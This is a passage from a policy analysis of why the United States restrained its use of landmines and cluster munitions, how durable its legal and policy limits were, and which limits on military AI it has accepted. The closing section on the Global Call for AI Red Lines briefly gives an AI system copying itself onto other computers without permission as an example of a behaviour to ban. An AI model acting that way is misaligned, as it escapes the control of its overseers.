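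The best-known case is Textron, which made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Petrova cites flattering newspaper headlines from 2003 about a "civilian friendly" cluster bomb and Textron's work on "a more humane bomb". But the Oslo negotiators did not exempt the bomb from the ban, and investors began to treat Textron as a maker of banned weapons. Norway's government pension fund, one of the largest investors in the world, excluded the company in 2009. In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb, and American production of cluster munitions ended.

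Stigma helped end Textron's production of cluster bombs, as campaigners claim. But it seems to have affected the company mainly through the White House, which controlled its export sales, and less through its shareholders. Textron kept making the weapon for seven years after Norway's government pension fund excluded the company. When it stopped, it cited falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get government approval for foreign sales. By then it relied on customers abroad, and Obama's suspension of transfers to Saudi Arabia in May 2016 had cut off one of them. The bomb was also a small product for a company with annual sales above $13 billion.

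Elbit's cancellation of the M999 shell is a clearer example of investor pressure, but the Pentagon could still buy the American version of the shell from Tomer, which is state-owned and has no private shareholders to object. Divestment can persuade a company to leave the business, but a government can still own the factory itself or buy from another government that does.

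## Did stigma restrain the United States, or did it not need these weapons?

American forces stopped using antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions mainly because they had little need for either in the wars they fought. Stigma had more effect on the weapons the Pentagon developed and on the limits that Obama and Biden set while no American war depended on mines or cluster munitions. The United States set this restraint aside when Ukraine needed the weapons, and supplied both.

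Two explanations fit most of the facts. One is that stigma, or shared disapproval, deterred even a country that had joined neither ban from using the weapons. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, took this view in *Cluster Bombs* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), writing that norms against mines and cluster munitions have "shaming and shrinking effects" on otherwise responsible governments that use them.

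On the low-need explanation, the United States gave up very little. Johnson (2018), in *Cluster Munitions and Rearming for Great Power Competition*, points out that for 25 years the United States fought weak states and insurgents who could not challenge it in the air, and that precision weapons could hit most of the targets that mattered. Supporters of the ban also argue that armies can do without cluster munitions. Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn't need to return to failed cluster munitions*, write that many more accurate and reliable weapons have become available since the Cold War. If they are right, an army could stop using cluster munitions even if it felt no stigma.

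Both explanations predict that American forces would leave these weapons in storage while fighting insurgents. They differ on other points:

| | Stigma explanation | Low-need explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When use falls | After a campaign against the weapon gains strength | When the fighting no longer calls for it |
| Similar weapons that no treaty bans | Use continues | Use falls too |
| When a large land war makes the weapon useful | Restraint holds, or gives way slowly | Restraint gives way quickly |
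| Replacements | The government accepts ones that cost more or do less | The government buys only what works better |
| Other states outside the treaties | Many hold back even at war | Those fighting large wars use the weapon |

### Mine use fell before the campaign began

Large-scale American mine use ended with the Gulf War in 1991, six years before governments adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. Campaigners were only beginning to organise. John Troxell's Army War College article *Landmines: Why the Korea Exception Should Be the Rule* (2000) dates the first anti-mine coalition to 1991 and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to 1992. No president limited the use of mines until 1996.

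American commanders already had their own reasons to distrust mines. GAO found that some were reluctant to lay them anywhere American or allied troops might have to cross. A joint report by the services described commanders as "afraid to use conventional and scatterable mines" because the mines might kill their own side. American forces had more than 200,000 persistent antipersonnel mines in the region and reported using none. The Army had restricted live training with these mines because it considered them dangerous, and one officer told GAO that his unit suffered ten casualties from them while training in Germany for the war.

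Scatterable mines also hindered a fast attack. According to one Pentagon report, neither the Air Force nor the Navy could accurately track where its Gator minefields were or how long they would stay live. Johnson quotes Robert Gard, a retired lieutenant general, who called the mines "counter-productive" because they slowed American units and caused casualties among them. The services attributed no casualties to American mines, but they could not identify the mines that killed or injured 46 Americans.

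Johnson replies that Gard was judging mines by a war in which the Americans were attacking, whereas an outnumbered defender wants to slow the enemy down. The Pentagon similarly objected that GAO could not judge the usefulness of mines from a single war. Both objections are fair, but they support the explanation that the United States had little need for these weapons, because after 1991 it mostly fought wars in which it was attacking or the enemy had no large formations to stop.

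Cluster munitions endangered American troops more than American mines did. GAO counted 22 Americans killed and 58 injured by unexploded submunitions in the Gulf War, according to its 2002 figures. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) put the deaths at 25 or more, and the Army blamed 16 of them on improper handling. Duds covered 20 miles of one division's supply route, and disposal teams needed about five days to clear two lanes through them. Some commanders hesitated to fire cluster munitions into areas their units would later enter.

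American and British forces used cluster munitions on a large scale against the Iraqi army in the 2003 invasion, despite fears for their own troops. Heavy use ended after the invasion, when American forces were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Cluster Munitions until 2008. The only known American cluster munition strike since the invasion was in Yemen in 2009.

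This timing rules out the treaties as the original cause of restraint. It leaves open the possibility that they helped to sustain it.

### The comparison with anti-vehicle mines

The mine ban treaty may have restrained the United States in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces are not known to have used the antipersonnel mines they had in the region, but they made heavy use of cluster munitions, which no treaty yet banned. The mine treaty also created a practical difficulty. Before the war, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, noted that Qatar, a likely American headquarters, might breach the treaty by letting American mines cross its territory.

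Anti-vehicle mines cast doubt on this reading. If the ban had caused the restraint, American forces should have gone on using these mines, which no treaty banned. Instead, they appear to have stopped. An expert interviewed by CBS News said that the United States had not used them in any meaningful way between the Gulf War and 2026. The War Zone mentions unconfirmed reports of Gator use in Afghanistan in 2001. The confirmed American record between 1991 and 2026 is one antipersonnel mine incident and no use of anti-vehicle mines.

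The United States usually used antipersonnel mines together with antitank mines, to protect them, which weakens the comparison. Gator canisters, which held both kinds, supplied 99 percent of the mines it used in 1991. *United States Army Operations Under the Ottawa Convention* (Jones 1999), a master's thesis by an Army major, cites Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's complaint in the Second World War that most of his mines at El Alamein were antitank mines, which infantry could walk over safely and clear fairly easily. If stigma made antipersonnel mines unusable, it would have made antitank mines less useful too.

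But the United States also had many antitank mines that were not mixed with antipersonnel ones. GAO's inventory for 2002 lists about 7.5 million antitank mines, about 5.9 million of them outside mixed dispensers. More than four million of those were in artillery shells that held only antitank mines. Gunners could fire these shells alone, although the mines would then have had no antipersonnel mines to protect them. Presidential policy also allowed American forces to use mixed systems anywhere until Obama restricted their use in September 2014.

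Stigma might have spread from antipersonnel mines to all mines, because many people do not distinguish between types of landmine. Nobody has shown that this influenced American commanders. The comparison therefore greatly reduces the credit the ban deserves for American non-use, but it does not rule out some effect.

The apparent American use of antitank mines near Shiraz in 2026 also fits the low-need explanation, since mobile missile launchers had again created a need for Gator.

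### What happened when the need grew

A war with Russia or China would give the United States more reason to use both weapons. Johnson cites wargames by RAND, the research organisation where he worked, in which Russian forces overran the Baltic states in 60 hours or less. NATO would want mines to slow such an advance and cluster munitions to hit artillery and air defences, which spread out and move often, so a precise strike on one point may achieve little. Johnson was writing in 2018, a few months after the Pentagon dropped its deadline for giving up unreliable cluster munitions. A spokesman had said that losing them would create a "critical capability gap".

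As the Russian threat grew, the United States loosened its rules on cluster munitions but twice tightened those on antipersonnel mines. If need alone had decided policy, both sets of rules should have loosened. Obama restricted mines in September 2014, six months after Russia annexed Crimea, and Biden did so in June 2022, four months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Roque's *Pentagon's 2020 landmine policy set to stay for now* quotes a Pentagon spokesman who, a year before Biden's decision, called mines "a vital tool in conventional warfare" that the military could not responsibly give up. The military argument for mines was becoming stronger when Biden restricted them, so pressure from campaigners and their allies in Congress explains his decision better than low need does, unless he thought the Pentagon was exaggerating.

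Still, the new rule was easy for Biden to adopt because no American troops were fighting Russia. Refusing Ukraine would have been harder, and he eventually sent it both landmines and cluster munitions.

The delays in arming Ukraine may show that stigma had some effect, though the delay over mines is better evidence than the delay over cluster shells. Biden took 16 months from the start of the invasion to approve the cluster shells, although the United States had huge stocks. But he also took 11 months to promise Abrams tanks and about a year and a half to approve transfers of F-16 fighters, and no treaty bans those. In late 2022 the Pentagon began sending Ukraine artillery shells that scatter antitank mines, which the mine ban allows, about two years before it sent antipersonnel mines, which the ban prohibits.

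The gap may have other causes. Ukraine's membership of the Mine Ban Treaty made the transfer awkward. The administration also said that foot soldiers had come to lead Russia's attacks, and antitank mines are little use against them. Even if stigma explains the whole gap, it only delayed the transfer.

Military need also does not explain why the Pentagon lifted its limits on antipersonnel mines in December 2025. The Russian threat had been clear for almost four years, but a new president had taken office that January. His administration was also retreating from civilian protection more generally. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the United States had helped to found a multinational group on protecting civilians but sent no delegation to its meeting that September. An administration that cares less about criticism of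 these weapons would probably drop the limits even if its military needs stayed the same.

### Did the United States pay for replacements?

An army with no use for a weapon does not spend money on a substitute. Spending on replacements is therefore a sign that something other than low need restrained the army, especially if the replacements are worse in some way.

By 2021, the Pentagon had spent more than $2 billion on possible replacements for antipersonnel mines. That averages roughly $90 million a year, which is less than it spent making the mines in 1997 alone and a small amount by the standards of the American defense budget.

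Some of the spending also served American troops. According to GAO, military reports written after the Gulf War included requests for scatterable mines that soldiers could switch on and off to let their own side through. Such a mine would solve the mobility problem but would not comply with the treaty, because a passer-by could set it off while it was switched on.

The systems in development before 2020 went further than that, since a soldier had to set off each one. Somebody would have to watch the ground day and night and decide when to fire, so these systems would save much less labour than an ordinary minefield. The requirement helped mobility little more than an off switch would, but it brought the weapon within the treaty. It is probably the clearest sign that the ban, or the stigma behind it, influenced American weapons. That influence has since weakened, because the December 2025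 memo does not require a soldier to fire each new mine.

Jones compared antipersonnel mines with other weapons and concluded that none could fully replace them, so following the treaty would put the Army at some risk. Troxell cites a study which found that mines in general, not just antipersonnel mines, make a defender's other weapons 1.5 to 2.5 times as effective. If these officers are right, Obama and Biden gave up a real capability outside Korea. But this would have mattered only in a large defensive war, and the United States did not fight one while their limits applied.

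The Pentagon paid for only part of the change to its cluster munitions. After Gates set his 2018 deadline, the Army developed a warhead for its guided rockets that scatters tungsten fragments instead of submunitions. The fragments leave no live duds, but they are less effective against tanks than submunitions built to pierce armour. When the Pentagon dropped the deadline, it had no replacement ready for most of its stockpile. There was also a reason other than stigma to want fewer duds, since American troops had complained about them in 1991.

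### How other states outside the treaties behaved

If stigma strongly restrained states outside the treaties, some of them would avoid the weapons even in a major war. Russia, however, has fired cluster munitions in Ukraine, and Human Rights Watch (2025) found that Russian forces modified commercial drones to scatter antipersonnel mines around the city of Kherson. Myanmar, which is fighting a civil war, has also used both weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists Iran, Thailand and Ukraine as other recent users of cluster munitions, all in armed conflicts with neighbours or regional enemies.

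The table compares the United States with five other states outside both treaties. The cluster munition columns cover mid-2025 to mid-2026 and come from Human Rights Watch and The National (2026). The mine column follows FCNL's list of producers, except that it counts the United States by known production instead of permission to produce.

| State | Used cluster munitions | New cluster munition production | Active antipersonnel mine production |
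|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | None reported | Yes | No, but keeps the option |
| India | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Unconfirmed reports | Yes | No |
| South Korea | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Unconfirmed reports | None found | None known |

China, India and South Korea have also not been fighting large land wars, so their non-use is weak evidence of whether they feel any stigma. Non-use is common among countries outside the cluster convention. UN News (2025) reports that only ten countries had used cluster munitions in the previous 15 years, about one in eight of those outside the convention. Most of the others had no war in which they needed them. The American record of not using these weapons is therefore less unusual than it first appears.

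Production sets the United States apart more clearly. The other five states have all recently made cluster munitions, and three are actively making antipersonnel mines. The United States is not known to be making either weapon. Stigma may be part of the reason, as Textron's exit suggests. But the United States also had enormous stocks left from the Cold War and could go decades without making more. It is now buying new cluster shells from Israel, so the difference is narrower than it appears in the table.

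Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) claims that stigma influences states outside the convention, citing protests by Israel and Cambodia when enemies allegedly used cluster munitions against them. This evidence is weak because a government loses nothing by condemning a weapon when an enemy fires it, and Israel has since resumed production. Better evidence would be a government at war that had cluster munitions and suitable targets but chose to use a less effective weapon.

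### What Americans think of cluster munitions

Stigma could also restrain a government through its voters. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) tested whether Americans object to particular weapons or only to the harm they do. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 American adults a scenario in which Japan was in conflict with China and Russia. Each person judged ten pairs of possible American strikes on an enemy munitions factory.

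The researchers randomly varied four features of each strike: whether the target was Chinese or Russian, whether the chance of success was 65 or 95 percent, whether the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people, and whether the weapon was conventional, cluster, cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much the weapon itself mattered when expected deaths and the chance of success stayed the same.

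Casualties affected approval most, but people also approved less of cluster munitions than of other conventional weapons. The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. People disapproved much more strongly of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Americans therefore seem to have a mild aversion to cluster munitions that does not depend only on how many people a strike is expected to kill.

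Even this result may overstate the stigma. The scenario fixed the number of people the attack would kill, but some respondents may still have been reacting to harm because they expected duds to kill people later. The online sample matched the population by age, sex and ethnicity but was not fully representative, and the experiment did not cover landmines.

Opinion about a real decision was less consistent. Allison and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which more Democrats supported than opposed Biden's decision to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, while most Republicans opposed it. This suggests that party loyalty or views about helping Ukraine easily outweighed any aversion to the weapon. A president who wanted to use cluster munitions would probably face criticism from campaigners and some members of Congress, but not widespread public opposition.

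### A mixed explanation

The evidence best fits a mixed explanation, in which stigma discouraged the United States from using these weapons and the restraint held while the country had little need for them.

A simple inequality makes this more precise. Suppose a government uses a weapon when its military benefit, *B*, is greater than its ordinary costs, *C*, plus a political price, *P*, that stigma adds:

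*B* > *C* + *P*

If a weapon's military benefit is smaller than its ordinary drawbacks, including the danger to the government's own troops, the army leaves it alone whether or not it carries a stigma. If the benefit is greater than those drawbacks and the political damage combined, the government uses the weapon and accepts the criticism. Stigma changes the decision only when the benefit outweighs the ordinary drawbacks but not the added political damage.

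For antipersonnel mines, *B* was probably below *C* in most American wars since 1991. American commanders had little use for mines that could hinder their own troops, so almost nothing about the size of *P* can be inferred from their restraint. Obama's and Biden's limits are more informative, because both presidents accepted some military risk to reduce the use of a stigmatised weapon. The Pentagon's work on mines that only a soldier can set off is also more informative. These cases suggest that *P* was real but modest. In Ukraine, *B* grew until it exceeded *C* + *P*, and the United States sent the weapons.

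The order in which the United States relaxed its restraint also fits a mixed account, in which both stigma and need matter. Antipersonnel mines probably carry more stigma than cluster munitions, since their treaty is older and has far more members, so rising need should weaken restraint on cluster munitions first. The Pentagon loosened its rules on cluster munitions in 2017 and on mines in 2020, and Biden sent Ukraine cluster shells 16 months before he sent mines. But the military may have wanted cluster munitions more, in which case need alone would explain the order.

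An explanation that combines stigma and military need is easy to defend because it can fit almost any outcome. If the United States uses a weapon, a defender can say that need was high, and if it does not, that stigma was strong enough. The explanation is useful only if it is consistent with evidence that could have contradicted it.

The most useful evidence would be records of what commanders asked for. If stigma mattered on the battlefield, there should be cases in which a commander requested mines or cluster munitions for a military reason but superiors refused, or in which planners left these weapons out, because of the political consequences. Such cases should be rare, even in complete records, if low need is the whole explanation. The air campaign against the Islamic State would be a good place to look because the Air Force dropped thousands of other bombs there but no cluster munitions.

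The mines near Shiraz could also test the stigma explanation. Yager asked Hegseth whether American forces had dropped antipersonnel mines along with the antitank ones. If the Air Force had standard mixed canisters available but used antitank mines alone to avoid the banned antipersonnel kind, some stigma survived even after the Pentagon lifted its limits. If it dropped the usual mix, or used antitank mines alone simply because its targets were vehicles, the case does not support the stigma explanation.

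Future purchases may be better evidence than wartime decisions, because budgets are easier to check. The Pentagon says it needs antipersonnel mines, its rules now allow it to make them, and its existing stock is ageing. If stigma was the main obstacle, orders should follow now that the administration is less sensitive to it. If the Pentagon lets the stock expire without ordering more, the most likely explanation is that it never needed the mines as much as it said.

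## Which limits lasted when presidents changed?

The limits that lasted longest mostly ruled out things the military had already given up. No president has brought back long-lived mines, and every administration since 1999 has said it follows Amended Protocol II, a set of treaty rules on mines. Limits on self-destructing mines depended on who was president. Congress has renewed its restriction on cluster munition exports every year since 2009, but a president can waive it in a day.

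### Policies that one signature can cancel

Presidents and Pentagon leaders set nearly all the limits on what American forces may use. The table shows how long each policy lasted.

| Policy | In force | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines: Clinton | 1996 to 1998 | About 2 |
| Landmines: Clinton | 1998 to February 2004 | Nearly 6 |
| Landmines: Bush | February 2004 to June 2014 | 10.3 |
| Landmines: Obama | June 2014 to January 2020 | 5.6 |
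| Landmines: Trump | January 2020 to June 2022 | 2.4 |
| Landmines: Biden | June 2022 to December 2025 | 3.4 |
| Landmines: Hegseth | Since December 2025 | 1 so far |
| Cluster munitions: Cohen | 2001 to June 2008 | About 7 |
| Cluster munitions: Gates | June 2008 to November 2017 | 9.4 |
| Cluster munitions: Shanahan | Since November 2017 | 9 so far |

Every president who inherited a landmine policy from the other party replaced it, and each replacement since Obama's has come sooner than the one before. George W. Bush replaced the policy 37 months after taking office, Obama after 65, Trump after 36, Biden after 17, and Trump after 10 in his second term.

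These policies also took longer to put into effect than to cancel. Obama announced his limits in 2014 but did not issue them as a formal directive until January 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). The Pentagon issued instructions for carrying out Biden's policy in March 2023, nine months after he announced it. Hegseth used half a sentence to cancel those instructions in his Department of War memo.

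A president can also ignore a policy without cancelling it. Biden had called Trump's position on landmines "reckless", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*. Biden's own policy prohibited transfers, but he sent mines to Ukraine anyway, and nobody outside the executive branch had the power to enforce the policy against him.

Limits with distant deadlines were especially likely to fail. Leahy's moratorium on mine use was due to start in 1999, Clinton aimed to join the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006, and Gates's one percent rule was to apply in full after 2018. None of the three took effect. Gates had allowed no waivers to his rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), but a deputy secretary replaced the whole policy before the deadline. A deadline many years away is easy to accept because a later government will have to comply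 with it, and that government can also cancel it.

Bush's promise to stop using long-lived mines after 2010 is the one limit that lasted. The Pentagon kept it, and Hegseth wrote in his memo that the department "will continue its commitment not to employ persistent landmines". American commanders had distrusted these mines since at least the Gulf War, so the promise took away little that they wanted to use.

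### The mine export moratorium

The 1992 moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines barred sales, transfers and export licences under the Arms Export Control Act, the main law on weapons exports. It also barred aid under the Foreign Assistance Act to provide the mines. In the Congressional Record (2014), Leahy recalls that the Senate voted 100 to 0 to ban these exports.

Congress first set the moratorium for one year, then extended it repeatedly. The last extension, in December 2007, set the period at 22 years from October 23, 1992, so it ended in October 2014. The trade-law website CustomsMobile reproduces the statute alongside amendments to related law as recent as December 2025 and lists no later extension. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor describes the moratorium as continuing, but the latest extension it cites also ran only to 2014.

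The statutory moratorium has probably lapsed, although campaigners and others commonly treat it as current law. FCNL says Biden's transfers in 2024 "broke a 32-year U.S. ban on exports". That fairly describes American practice, but the law had apparently expired ten years earlier.

Other restraints remained after 2014, but they all came from the executive branch. A State Department regulation had suspended all licences, sales and transfers of antipersonnel mines "until further notice", according to a Human Rights Watch briefing. In January 1997 the Clinton administration had promised to observe a "permanent ban" on exports. Congress did not make the ban permanent and kept extending the moratorium a few years at a time.

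### The yearly clause on cluster munitions

The restriction on exporting cluster munitions is a clause in the government's annual spending laws. Obama signed the first full version in December 2009. It prohibits military aid, export licences, sales and transfers involving cluster munitions or the technology to make them, unless the exports meet two conditions:

- No more than one percent of the submunitions remain unexploded "across the range of intended operational environments".
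- The agreement with the recipient says that it will use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets, and not where civilians are known to be present or in areas where they normally live.

The dud-rate requirement is strict because a weapon must meet it under the conditions where an army would fire it, including soft ground and thick vegetation, not just on a proving ground.

The one percent rule expires every year, but it has outlasted the mine moratorium's last extension. Congress has to pass some kind of spending law every year, and copying last year's wording takes less effort than arguing over it. This also makes the rule hard to strengthen. The Intercept (2022) criticised a House subcommittee led by Barbara Lee, a California Democrat, for keeping the rule after Russia's invasion of Ukraine instead of moving closer to the international ban.

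The clause covers only exports, so the Pentagon can fire its old cluster munitions or buy new ones without breaching it.

### How Biden bypassed the clause

The shells that Biden wanted to send Ukraine in 2023 failed the one percent test even by the Pentagon's own figure of up to 2.35 percent. The administration got around the clause in four steps, all on July 7, 2023:

1. Biden delegated two powers under the Foreign Assistance Act to his secretary of state, Antony Blinken.
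2. Blinken used section 506(a)(1), known as presidential drawdown authority, to give Ukraine up to $800 million in weapons and services from the Pentagon's own supplies. This required him to find that there was an unforeseen emergency which no other law could meet.
3. The one percent clause still applied, so Blinken also used section 614(a)(1). This section allows aid that the president considers "important to the security interests of the United States", regardless of export law or of the laws that fund foreign aid. The clause is in one of those funding laws, so Blinken could set it aside. He did so for up to $122 million of aid.
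4. The State Department sent Congress a notice and a written justification. The aid did not need a vote.

Officials confirmed six days later that the shells had reached Ukraine.

The president need only find that aid, such as the shells for Ukraine, is "important" to American security. Human Rights Watch says the president must find such aid "vital", but the statute, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, requires that only for sales, under section 614(a)(2). Biden had also delegated the section 614(a)(2) power in January 2021, for up to $6.8 million in sales of cluster munition technology to South Korea.

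The waiver became routine. Between July 2023 and November 20, 2024, the administration sent Congress at least eleven notices that it was using section 614(a)(1) for cluster munitions or intended to. Six of the notices have public ceilings, which total $414 million. Human Rights Watch counts at least seven completed transfers up to October 2024. This count may be lower because some notices had not yet led to a delivery.

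The waiver also removed the clause's conditions on use. Ukraine promised in writing not to use the munitions in "civilian-populated urban environments", but the clause bans their use wherever civilians normally live, including villages.

The clause's one effect was to make the administration put its reasons for waiving it in writing and tell Congress how much aid the waiver covered. Much of what the public knows about the transfers comes from these notices, although they do not give the number of shells.

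### What law covered the mines sent in 2024?

The administration defended the mine transfers mainly on military grounds. Austin told reporters that Ukraine had asked for the mines, "and so I think it's a good idea", according to Human Rights Watch's *Proposed US Landmine Transfers Gravely Threaten Civilians* (2024). For the second transfer, on December 2, the Pentagon cited drawdown authority in an announcement reprinted in Defence Leaders' *US Sends Anti-Personnel Landmines To Ukraine To Stem Russian Advances* (2024). It had used the same authority for most of the cluster shells. That authority let the Pentagon give away its own weapons, but citing it did not explain how the transfer fitted with the mine moratorium.

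The next day Biden (2024), in *Memorandum on Delegation of Authority Under Section 614(a)(1)*, gave Blinken the power to waive the usual laws for up to $63 million in aid to Ukraine. The memorandum doesn't specify a weapon. The December waiver may well have been for cluster munitions, although its timing suggests a link to the mines. Biden had signed a memorandum with the same wording on November 1, for up to $76 million, and the State Department told Congress that day that the money was for cluster munitions.

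If the moratorium had expired in 2014, the administration did not need to waive it. If it was still in force, section 614(a)(1) might not have been enough to waive it, because Congress had put the moratorium in a defense authorization act rather than the Foreign Assistance Act or the Arms Export Control Act. No public document establishes which view the administration took.

### What Congress voted on

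The House of Representatives voted at least four times in 2023 and 2024 on banning cluster munition transfers, and rejected the ban each time.

| Date | Ban on transfers to | For | Against | Republicans for | Democrats for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 13, 2023 | Ukraine | 147 | 276 | 98 | 49 |
| September 27, 2023 | Any country | 160 | 269 | 85 | 75 |
| September 28, 2023 | Similar to the previous day's | 178 | — | 90 | 88 |
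| June 13, 2024 | Not specified | 134 | 286 | — | — |

The July vote was on an amendment by Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican. According to NTD's *House Votes Down Amendment Stopping Cluster Bombs Going to Ukraine*, 121 Republicans and 155 Democrats voted against it. The night before, Republicans on the Rules Committee had rejected a broader ban with sponsors from both parties and put forward Greene's version instead, as Antiwar.com reported in *House Votes Down Amendment to Block Cluster Bomb Shipments to Ukraine*. The House therefore did not vote on the broader ban that month, and Democrats who opposed cluster munitions could vote only for a measure that singled out Ukraine.

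The September amendments had sponsors from both parties, and Democratic support rose. On September 27, 132 Republicans and 137 Democrats voted against the ban, Common Dreams reported. The next day's version, by Republican Thomas Massie and Democrat Jim McGovern, won the most votes of the four, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan effort to ban transfer of cluster munitions fails*. By June 2024, support had fallen to 134 votes, according to BillSponsor's *House Amendment 974 to House Bill 8070* (2024).

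Even if Massie and McGovern's amendment had passed, Biden might have been able to waive the new ban as he had waived the old clause, unless Congress had expressly prevented him. They offered the amendment to the State Department and foreign aid spending bill, the kind of law that section 614(a)(1) allows a president to set aside.

Some members of Congress tried to make the limits permanent. From 2007, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy repeatedly introduced the Cluster Munitions Civilian Protection Act, which would have applied the one percent rule to American forces as well as to exports. The bill, which would also have let the president waive the rule for security reasons, never became law.

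Other members of Congress wanted looser limits. In September 2022 the senior Republicans on the four House and Senate committees for defense and foreign affairs wrote to the administration about Biden's new landmine policy, asking among other things how commanders could seek waivers to use mines outside Korea. In March 2023, senior members of the same committees urged Biden to send Ukraine cluster munitions, which he did four months later.

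### The treaty the United States did join

Amended Protocol II has bound the United States since 1999, through five changes of president. Bush in 2004, Trump in 2020 and Hegseth in 2025 all loosened policy on self-destructing antipersonnel mines, but each stayed within the protocol. Hegseth's memo still describes the protocol's rules as American obligations.

This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the protocol allows the mines that the Pentagon most wants to keep. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the United States reported in 2015 that its antipersonnel mines for Korea met the protocol's technical standards. No president is known to have wanted a mine that the protocol forbids. A better test would be whether American forces obey the protocol's rules when it is inconvenient, for example by warning villagers before dropping mines near Shiraz.

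### Destroyed stocks and closed factories

Destroying weapons is potentially the strongest limit, but the United States made little use of it. A new president can cancel a policy on the first day but cannot bring back weapons that a predecessor destroyed.

Obama and Biden both promised to destroy the antipersonnel mines that were not needed for Korea. Yet officials put the stockpile at about three million in both 2014 and 2022. Either the military had destroyed few of the mines covered by that figure, or officials were repeating an old estimate. Hegseth has since ruled out destroying usable mines.

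The Pentagon also kept most of its cluster munitions. In July 2023, a senior official said it still had "hundreds of thousands" of the type of shell it was about to send Ukraine. If it had replaced and destroyed its unreliable munitions by 2018, as Gates intended, Biden would have had few or none to send.

Closed production lines have delayed new purchases. Shanahan's policy of November 2017 allowed the Pentagon to buy new types of cluster munition, but the Pentagon did not sign the Tomer contract until September 2025, almost eight years later. Testing the shell took up part of that time. No American company had made cluster munitions for about a decade, according to FCNL's *36 Organizations Urge US to Stop Purchase of Cluster Munitions*, so the Pentagon bought from Israel.

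Antipersonnel mines have been out of production for longer. Trump's first policy allowed new ones for 29 months, but the Pentagon bought none. The United States last bought long-lived antipersonnel mines in 1990, when it paid $1.9 million for nearly 80,000, or about $24 each. At that price, cost would be a minor obstacle to making simple mines again. The self-destructing mines the United States made in 1997 cost about $260 each. A manufacturer would need time to set up a new production line and find suppliers, but the Pentagon could easily afford it.

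### The forms of restraint compared

| Form | Who can undo it | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine policies | The president, or the defense secretary if the president agrees, at once | 2 to 10 years each | Each new president from the other party replaced the policy he inherited |
| Rule against long-lived mines | The same | Outside Korea since 1996, everywhere since the end of 2010 | Every president kept it |
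| Gates's cluster munition policy | The Pentagon, at once | 9.4 years | Cancelled before its deadline |
| Mine export moratorium | Congress, by repealing it or letting it expire | 22 years by its wording | Probably lapsed in 2014; first known transfer in 2024 |
| Yearly cluster munition clause | Congress, by dropping it; the president can waive it | Since 2009 | Renewed every year, waived repeatedly from 2023 |
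| Amended Protocol II | Probably the president, with a year's notice | Since 1999 | Every later policy stayed within it |
| Destroyed stocks and closed factories | Anyone with the money, over several years | Mine production stopped in 1997, cluster munition production in 2016 | Slowed new purchases; the old stocks were still available |

### Would joining the treaties have made the limits last?

Members can leave both treaties on six months' notice, as the recent European withdrawals show.

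Leaving the bans would probably be much easier for the United States than joining them. Joining requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Pomper considers virtually impossible to get for the cluster munition ban. But presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. If the United States had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, an administration willing to issue the Hegseth order could probably have given notice to leave it instead.

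If the United States had joined the landmine ban, it would have had to wait to leave, possibly for years, because a member at war cannot leave until the war ends, and American forces have been fighting somewhere for most of the past 25 years. A president could ignore that rule only by openly breaking the treaty, whereas Trump could end Biden's landmine policy without breaking any law.

The more important difference is that members must destroy their weapons. If the United States had joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2006, as Clinton planned, it would have had to destroy its antipersonnel mines by about 2011, except for a few kept for training. Biden would have had none to give Ukraine in 2024. A later president could still have left the treaty, but would have had to order new mines and wait for them. Similarly, Poland has left the treaty but still has to make the mines it wants.

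The Convention on Cluster Munitions would have given an early member until 2018 to destroy its stocks, the same year as Gates's deadline. But a member has to report its progress every year, while Gates required no public reports. Under the convention, the Pentagon could have asked for more time, but it would have had to explain the delay to other governments.

These benefits depend on members obeying the treaty, and Ukraine accepted American antipersonnel mines while it still belonged to the mine ban. If enough senators had supported either treaty to approve it, opposition in Washington would already have been weak, so some of the later restraint would have come from that political support rather than from the treaty. Even so, the limits set by joining would probably have outlasted most of the presidential policies, mainly because the mines and shells would have been gone before a president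 wanted them back.

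## What limits on AI has the United States accepted or refused so far?

The United States has accepted a few limits on military AI, all of which a president or defense secretary can drop without asking Congress. The Pentagon has its own policy on autonomous weapons, and two presidents have reached understandings with China about human control. The country has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, rejected any United Nations control over AI, and blacklisted a company that wanted limits in its contract.

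| Proposed limit | American position | Form of what it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| International agreement on AI red lines | Rejects UN control over AI | Nothing |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed, but agreed to more talks | Non-binding conference texts |
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | Accepted since 2012 | Pentagon policy |
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Accepted, and affirmed with China in 2024 | Presidential policy and a joint statement |
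| Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Accepted in November 2026, by the treasury secretary's account | Spoken statement |
| A supplier's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Refused | Nothing |

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On September 22, 2025, a coalition of researchers, public figures and organisations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line can forbid a use of AI, such as mass surveillance, or a behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself onto other computers without permission. If a behaviour is banned, developers would have to make sure the system never does it, even when a user asks.

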